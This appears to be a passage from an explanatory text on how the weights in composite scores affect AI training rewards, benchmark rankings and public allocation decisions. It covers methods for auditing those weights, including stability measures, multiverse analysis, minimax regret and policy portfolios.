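Developers fix the weights when they train a model, but its users or regulators may later want different ones. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses a common form of training that raises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. In the idealised solution:

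new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose a prompt has a finite number of possible answers, and the reward is a weighted sum of their scores on several criteria. One answer is the single best under the training weights, and a different one is the single best under the weights people later use to judge the model. Gans proves that for every λ below some threshold, the model's expected score under the later weights is lower than that of a system that sees those weights before picking the best answer. As λ approaches zero, the trained model almost always gives the answer favoured by the training weights.

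The loss is a form of regret, like an agency's loss when it funds districts using the wrong specification. An invented example with three equally likely answers shows how the loss changes with λ. Answer X scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution, Y scores 0.7 and 0.8, and Z scores 0.1 and 0.3. Training weights helpfulness at 0.9 and caution at 0.1, so X is the best answer. People later weight the two equally, which makes Y the best, with a score of 0.75.

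| λ | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Probability of Z | Expected score under equal weights | Shortfall from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 42% | 37% | 21% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 35% | 2% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 8% | less than 0.1% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Training first reduces the shortfall, because Z scores badly under both sets of weights. Once Z has almost disappeared, stronger optimisation mainly replaces Y with X, and the shortfall grows again. The theorem guarantees a loss when optimisation is strong enough, but it doesn't imply that the loss grows at every step.

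The theorem assumes a system that can always find the best answer, which no real system can do. A developer could approximate it by generating several answers and choosing among them with the new weights. With eight answers, the untrained model would produce Y at least once 96 per cent of the time. After training with a λ of 0.05, this falls to 50 per cent, so choosing with the new weights can recover only part of the loss.

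Gans also proves that this form of training never lowers the expected value when the objective stays fixed and the reward measures it correctly. Building the weights into the model also takes less computation than generating many answers for every user. Gans recommends weaker optimisation when objectives may change or, if the developer has enough computing power, leaving the weights out of training and using them to select among generated answers.

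### Adding equity weights for groups

A developer could try to turn a rubric reward into an equity-weighted one by doubling the reward on prompts from a disadvantaged group. This would have no effect with GRPO. In the chest-pain example, doubling the rewards gives 1.188 and 1.375, but it also doubles their standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, so the advantages remain −1 and +1. The developer would have to apply the weight to the advantages instead or include more prompts from the disadvantaged group in the training data.

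An equity weight inside the reward matters when one answer affects several groups. If the model proposes ways to divide emergency aid, for instance, giving double weight to benefits for poorer households can change which proposal ranks first, and so which kind of proposal training favours.

The equity weights could also stay outside the model. Gans notes that fairness criteria differ between jurisdictions and change over time, and suggests training a model to make accurate predictions and applying the criteria in a separate decision rule. A relief agency could, for example, train a model to predict each household's losses from a flood and then use equity weights to decide whom to help. The agency could change the weights without retraining the model, and outsiders could inspect them. This works only if officials apply the rule properly. Gans shows that building fairness preferences into the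 model can be better if officials find the predictions too hard to use.

### Benchmark averages as composite scores

Developers often compare trained models by their average score on several benchmarks. That average is also a composite score, and its weights can change which model ranks first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested versions of Qwen3-8B on seven benchmarks: two each in writing, medicine and science, and one in dialogue. The table shows recalculated averages for three of the training methods.

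| Training method | Seven benchmarks, equal weights | Four subjects, equal weights | Without GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten groups of criteria | 52.2 | 49.3 | 52.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 50.4 | 47.2 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 49.9 | 47.5 | 53.0 |

Weighting the subjects equally doubles the weight of the dialogue benchmark relative to each of the others and moves fine-tuning ahead of the weighted sum. Dropping GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, puts fine-tuning first.

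GPQA-Diamond has a seventh of the stated weight but accounts for all of the grouped rubric's lead over fine-tuning. The model trained on grouped criteria scored 50.0 on it and the fine-tuned model 31.0, while the two were at most 2.5 points apart on every other benchmark. If the other six benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, the grouped rubric stays ahead as long as GPQA-Diamond has more than about 2.3 per cent of the total. A developer whose users never ask advanced science questions could reasonably leave GPQA-Diamond out and choose the fine-tuned model, although that model's lead would then be less than half a point and another training run might reverse it.

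## Auditing an objective that contains a composite score

A developer who compares models by a benchmark average can drop one benchmark and immediately see whether a different model ranks first. A score inside an optimiser or a training reward takes more work to check, because it affects people only through what the system does with it. The auditor has to change the score, rerun the system and compare the new decisions with the old ones.

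### Listing the choices

The auditor starts by listing every construction choice. For the agency with four districts and two grants, the list includes the three indicators, the survey behind them, districts as the map unit, min-max rescaling, equal weights and the arithmetic mean. It also includes λ, which sets how much the score counts in the objective, and the benefit estimate for each project. Both are outside the score but can change who gets a grant just as easily.

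Designers make some choices without noticing. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, give the example of taking the logarithm of income because everyone does. Another is moving a cut-off after the model is finished because the budget is smaller than expected. The National Academies found that the developers of the federal screening tool behind the Justice40 goal had published their data and code, but had said much less about why they chose particular thresholds. The tool also gave more weight to categories with more indicators, since each indicator gave low-income tracts another chance to qualify, and nobody had openly chosen those weights.

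### Agreeing on the alternatives in advance

For each choice, the auditor lists the alternatives that a competent designer could defend. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* describes a personnel officer who thinks aptitude should count about twice as much as experience and would accept any ratio within 20 per cent of that. The auditor would then consider only ratios from 1.6 to 2.4.

The auditor should publish this list, with the names of the people who approved it, before seeing any results. The published rank intervals of the Global Index on Responsible AI leave out the specifications that changed countries' ranks most, and Adeleke and colleagues justify the omission partly by citing the sensitivity results. If the list had been fixed beforehand, readers would not have to wonder whether the results had shaped it.

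Statisticians can approve the choice between z-scores and percentile ranks, but they have no special authority over how much poverty should count relative to old age. The people affected should have a say in that weighting. The National Academies describe community peer review, in which developers meet residents, pay them for their time and let them reject descriptions of their own neighbourhood. This is expensive, and a national agency can't do it everywhere, so the agency also has to justify which communities it chooses.

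### Rerunning the system

The table shows four specifications applied to the agency's problem, with λ set to 1. The last three columns show the regret from each pair of grants as a share of the best attainable value.

| Rescaling | Weight on poverty | Two highest scores | Best pair to fund | Regret, D and B | Regret, A and B | Regret, D and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1/3 | C, B | D, B | 0 | 5.7% | 1.6% |
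| Percentile rank | 1/3 | B, C | D, B | 0 | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Min-max | 0.6 | A, B | A, B | 8.8% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Percentile rank | 0.6 | B, A | A, B | 6.7% | 0 | 3.4% |

A and D are competing for a grant, even though D is never in the top two by score. C never gets a grant, but an auditor who looked only at the scores would conclude that it was competing with A, since each is in the top two half the time.

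The auditor would report that B gets a grant under every specification and that whether D or A gets one depends on the weight on poverty. If the agency funds D and B, its largest regret is 8.8 per cent. The rank intervals would be 1st to 4th for A, 1st to 2nd for B, 1st to 3rd for C and 3rd to 4th for D. The report should also describe who lives in A and D, since the regret figures don't show who loses a project.

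### Testing the scale of the scores

Halving every score changed the agency's choice in an earlier example, although the ranking stayed the same. An auditor can measure this sensitivity by multiplying all the scores by a factor k and finding where the choice switches. With λ at 1, multiplying the scores by k has the same effect as setting λ to k, so the choice switches at the two values found earlier, 0.68 and 4.32. The choice therefore stays the same if the scores shrink by up to 32 per cent or grow to about four times their size. Adding a constant to every score changes the choice once the constant exceeds 0.47. If nobody can explain why the scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 0.5, the agency has no good reason for preferring B to A.

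The objective's formula determines which of these tests are worth running. An auditor needs neither test for a rule that funds the top quarter of places, since the rule uses only their order. GRPO cancels both changes when it standardises the rewards for each prompt, so the auditor should instead test whether changing the relative gaps between rewards affects training.

### The share of weights that support a ranking

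Testing only a few weights can miss changes in the ranking between them. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* defines the stability of a ranking as the share of all possible weights that produce it. In the earlier example that varied the weight on poverty from 0 to 1, the order was C, B, D, A for weights below 0.351, so its stability is about 35 per cent. The top two stayed the same up to a weight of 0.515, so a funder that picks the two highest scores makes the same decision for about 52 per cent of the weights.

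If everyone involved wants a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, the full order holds in 75 per cent of that range. The choice of acceptable range can matter more than the calculation, which is another reason to settle the range first.

If only a small share of the possible weights produces a given order, that is weak evidence that somebody picked the weights to get it. The paper calls this share the order's stability, and uses a ranking of computer science departments that combines past citations with predicted ones. Changing the weight between them produces 336 different orders of the top 100. At a weight of 0.3, Cornell comes 11th, and the order has a stability of 0.3 per cent, which is the average for 336 orders. The most stable order has a stability of 2 per cent and puts Cornell 10th, but it requires a weight of 0.608.

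*The General Stability of Ranking* deals with this by giving partial credit to similar rankings:

general stability = sum of (share of weights × e^(−distance from the published ranking))

The user defines the distance. Suppose it is 1 for each grant that moves to another district. For the funder that picks the two highest scores, 51.5 per cent of weights leave both grants in place and 48.5 per cent move one, so the general stability is 0.515 + 0.485 × 0.368 = 0.69. A funder that considers any change unacceptable can set the distance to infinity, which brings the result back to 0.515.

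The earlier paper helps designers search for the most stable ranking within an acceptable range and suggests that such a ranking is more likely to be meaningful. The later paper uses stability only to check a ranking that has already been chosen. The later approach is safer, because raising the weight on citations from 0.3 to 0.608 changes what the ranking rewards, and greater stability doesn't justify that change.

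### Uncertain facts and disputed values

An auditor can average over uncertain facts. If the survey leaves doubt about how many households in C have no car, the agency can sample many plausible numbers, calculate each plan's value for each one, and fund the plan with the highest average value.

Averaging disputed weights hides the dispute. Suppose half of a council wants poverty to have a weight of 0.2 and the other half wants 0.8. C ranks first for one half and A for the other. At the average weight of 0.5, B ranks first, although no council member ranked it first. B may be a good compromise, since both halves rank it second, but the council should know that B is a compromise.

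Some choices, such as the weight on car ownership, involve uncertainty about both facts and values. The auditor can assign probabilities to the possible factual answers but should show separate results for each value judgment.

For the factual part, the software *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) calculates confidence sets for ranks. A marginal set is designed to contain one place's true rank with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Simultaneous sets are designed to contain the true ranks of all places at once, so they are usually wider.

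A simple version compares places in pairs. Suppose three tracts have estimated poverty rates of 29, 20 and 17 per cent, each with a standard error of 3.6 points. The difference between any two then has a standard error of 3.6 × √2 = 5.1 points. To rank one tract against the other two with 95 per cent confidence, a standard correction for multiple comparisons requires a gap of 11.4 points. The poorest and least poor tracts differ by 12 points, so the poorest ranks 1st or 2nd. To rank all three at once, the correction requires a gap of 12.2 points. No two tracts differ by that much, so each could rank anywhere from 1st to 3rd.

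Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. They rank the 50 largest American commuting zones by the incomes that children from different backgrounds go on to earn, using this formula:

welfare = −(1/θ) × ln[sum of (group's share × e^(−θ × group's average log income))]

Each group contains children whose parents had similar incomes. When θ (theta) is close to 0, the formula gives the ordinary average across groups. As θ rises, the worst-off group counts for more. Los Angeles ranks 39th and Bridgeport 7th when θ is 0, but Los Angeles overtakes Bridgeport at the highest values of θ because poorer children there do relatively well.

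Wienand and colleagues place one zone above another only if it has higher welfare at every θ in the chosen range. A zone's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of zones placed above it, and its worst is 50 minus the number placed below it. The table shows how many ranks the average zone could hold.

| Range of θ | Value disagreement alone | Value disagreement and sampling error |
|---|---|---|
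| 0 to 2 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 0 to infinity | 17.6 | 22.7 |

Perfect data would narrow the average interval by only four or five ranks. The rest of the width depends on how much people care about the worst-off children, which a larger survey can't settle. If Wienand and colleagues had published only the combined figures, an official might have paid for more data in the hope of resolving a moral disagreement.

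### Tracing changes with a multiverse analysis

After finding which decisions change, the auditor identifies which construction choices caused the changes. This is easy in the four districts, because the funded pair changes only with the weight on poverty. Larger systems need a more systematic method, such as the variance-based indices described earlier.

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to see whether a finding depends on how researchers prepare their data. Researchers repeat the analysis for every combination of reasonable choices. Simson and colleagues applied the method to models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They computed a result for each of the 61,440 combinations of nine design choices.

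The fairness measure compares two rates across racial groups: the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies, and the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly labels as insured. Its value is the largest gap between any two groups on either rate, so 0 means no gap and 1 is the worst possible result. Across the combinations, results covered the full range from 0 to 1.

| Choice | Share of the variation in fairness |
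|---|---|
| How to split the data into training and test sets | 37.5% |
| Interaction between the split and the cut-off | 31.3% |
| Cut-off for the final prediction | 8.1% |

Nearly a third of the variation came from one interaction, which an auditor who changed one choice at a time could have missed. The split mattered a surprising amount, perhaps partly because some groups were tiny. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01 per cent of the data. If only one or two of its members are in the test set, a single prediction can move the group's rate from 0 to 1.

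Simson and colleagues then evaluated each fixed model in 28 ways, varying, for instance, which racial groups to merge and which counties to include. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the fairness measure changed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the main evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. They call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking" and recommend that developers publish the results of every evaluation. This part of the analysis takes little compute because it requires no new training.

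### When each specification needs a training run

An optimiser can often solve a small allocation problem in seconds. But a training reward with ten disputed choices, each with two options, has 1,024 specifications, and each specification requires training a separate model. Few developers could afford to do this for a large language model.

Testing a random sample of the combinations reduces the number of training runs. When Simson and colleagues used 1 per cent of theirs, about 614, the estimated importance of the choices had a correlation of 0.996 with the full results. The rank correlation was only 0.53, because the sample was enough to identify the few important choices but not to rank the many minor ones correctly. These estimates are good enough for deciding what to investigate, but 614 training runs is still far too many for most developers.

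For a language model, the auditor can generate answers once and recalculate their rewards under every specification. If the same answers rank highest each time, the disputed choice probably matters little at the start of training. But training can produce answers that the stored set doesn't contain. For example, the average length of one medical model's answers more than tripled during training. Rescoring is therefore best for choosing the few specifications to test with a full training run.

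Auditors can also start each run from a model trained under a similar specification. A proof by Kim and colleagues supports this for the p-mean, which gives more weight to people who receive little when p is lower. If a policy is best for one value of p, its shortfall at a higher value is at most a constant times the difference between the two values. The constant can be large, so the guarantee is useful mainly for values close together. A short run from an existing model may also leave the model too close to its old behaviour, making the specification look less important than it is.

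Smaller models take less compute to train but may respond differently to the same change in weights, as the two models in the process-diagram experiments did. Identical rewards also gave different results in those experiments, so auditors should repeat some runs without changing the reward. Otherwise they could easily mistake chance for an effect of the weights.

### Acting when specifications disagree

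An agency that must spend its budget without settling on a specification can choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret across all four, a rule known as minimax regret. This rule still favours D and A, with a regret of at most 5.4 per cent. Choosing them avoids a serious mistake but gives up B, which is in the best pair under every specification. The choice also depends heavily on the specification under which each plan does worst, so adding one extreme specification could change it.

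Another form of robust optimisation chooses the plan whose lowest possible value is highest. A specification that gives every plan a low score can dominate this comparison. Expressing regret as a share of the best attainable value reduces that problem.

A lottery can do better on average. If the agency funds B and tosses a coin between A and D, its expected regret is at most 4.4 per cent, though its actual regret can still reach 8.8 per cent. A lottery is also easier to defend than choosing between A and D by a disputed weight, because it gives them equal chances, but officials may find it hard to tell residents that they lost a project to a coin toss.

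Agencies can also prepare a small **portfolio of policies**. Kim and colleagues look for a set that contains a near-optimal policy for every value of p up to 1. Their algorithm finds the best policy for a very low p, then searches for the highest p at which that policy is still good enough. It adds a new policy there and repeats the search until p reaches 1. For two of their tests, the table shows the worst result across all values of p as a share of the best available welfare.

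| Policies in the portfolio | Simulated disaster relief | Health calls to mothers in India |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.2% |

For the health programme, two policies cover almost the whole range of p. Staff can compare how each affects women of different ages and education levels, which is much easier than debating the value of p. In these tests, "best available" means the best of a finite set of policies the researchers had already trained, so a policy outside that set might do better.

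Finding four policies for disaster relief required solving 43 optimisation problems. Another method solved only four and reached 92.1 per cent. In a third test, with a simulated taxi driver, the main algorithm's result fell from 97 per cent with three policies to 87 per cent with eight, probably because of randomness in the training. Someone must still choose a policy from the portfolio, and a portfolio built around p doesn't address disagreements about indicators.

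**Tiers** reduce how much money a tract can lose because of a small error. If a state replaces a single $1 million cut-off with three cut-offs worth a third of that each, a tract that narrowly misses one loses a third as much. But with three cut-offs instead of one, more tracts will be close to a cut-off.

A **partial ranking** leaves close cases unordered. If everyone accepts a poverty weight between 0.2 and 0.4, C always ranks above B, and both rank above A and D. The order of A and D depends on the weight, so the agency would publish them as unordered. This ranking works well if the agency has two grants to give to the highest-ranked districts. With three, the agency needs another way to choose between A and D, such as a lottery. If people accept any weight from 0 to 1, the partial ranking shows only that B and C are above D, which is too little to allocate two grants.

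### Oregon's analysis

In August 2026, staff presented a sensitivity analysis to Oregon's Environmental Justice Council, which was deciding on an index with about 40 indicators in six themes. *Staff Memorandum* (Main, 2026) describes four methods of measuring each indicator's influence on the score. All four ranked the share of adults without a college degree first, access to parks second and drought third. Air quality, lead and other direct exposures had strikingly little influence for an environmental justice index.

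The analysis led to one clear improvement, to the earthquake risk indicator, which had initially been the most influential. Staff looked into it, decided that the probability of damaging shaking was an inadequate measure of risk, and added data on bridges, roads, critical facilities and ground that could liquefy. They also recommended dropping two indicators that largely duplicated others, proximity to permitted air pollution sites and the number of freezing days. But they wanted to keep freezing days for coastal communities, because residents at a meeting in Astoria had said that frost makes travel there dangerous, which staff could not have learned from the correlations alone.

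Other parts of the analysis are less convincing. The rank correlations of 0.94 or more show that the four methods identify similar lists of influential indicators. The memo treats this as a strong sign of robustness, but tracts can still change places whenever the weights change, even if the same indicators drive the index under every method. The memo also reports many negative first-order sensitivity indices. A true first-order index is a ratio of variances and can't be negative, so these estimates point to a problem with the calculation, such as too few samples, and not to indicators mattering mainly through interactions, as the memo claims.

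The memo does not report how many tracts change rank under other specifications. It does report the effect of a smaller choice, in which three tracts changed category when staff switched from the geometric centre of a tract to the centre of its population to decide which tracts are coastal. The council would learn more about the consequences of its decision from a similar count for the weights than from another measure of influence.

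### Guidance and legal duties

The National Academies advise developers to test how indicators, thresholds, normalisation, weights, combination rules and the final designation criteria affect the results, and to publish the tests. Their committee wrote the report for the federal screening tool that went offline in 2025, but meant the advice for other developers too. The report recommends a ten-step guide from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) as a framework. The JRC also provides an auditing tool, and the Global Index on Responsible AI used an adapted version.

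This guidance is voluntary, and most of its tests cover only the score or the designation. An agency could follow all of it and still not know whether constructing the score differently would change where its optimiser sends repair crews.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to creating a legal duty. The systems it classes as high-risk include some that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to document what a system is designed to optimise and explain their key design choices. This documentation would cover much of the first step of an audit. The Act also requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, but it does not specifically require providers to rebuild a composite score under other specifications and rerun the system.

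### Manipulating the audit

An auditor can reach a desired conclusion by choosing which alternative specifications to include. Adding near-copies of the official version, for example, lowers the share of specifications under which a tract loses its funding. Near-copies barely change rank intervals, but a single extreme specification can widen an interval enough to make any index look useless.

Auditors can make both tricks easier to catch by grouping near-copies and counting each group once, and by naming the specification that sets each end of an interval. They can also let people who expect to lose from the official version nominate alternatives, under the same deadline and justification requirement.

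These rules don't make the list neutral, because somebody still decides which alternatives are defensible. But designers have even more freedom without an audit, since they can publish one specification and never reveal how the others would have turned out. Publishing the data and the formula limits that freedom most, because outsiders can then run their own audit, as they did with CalEnviroScreen.
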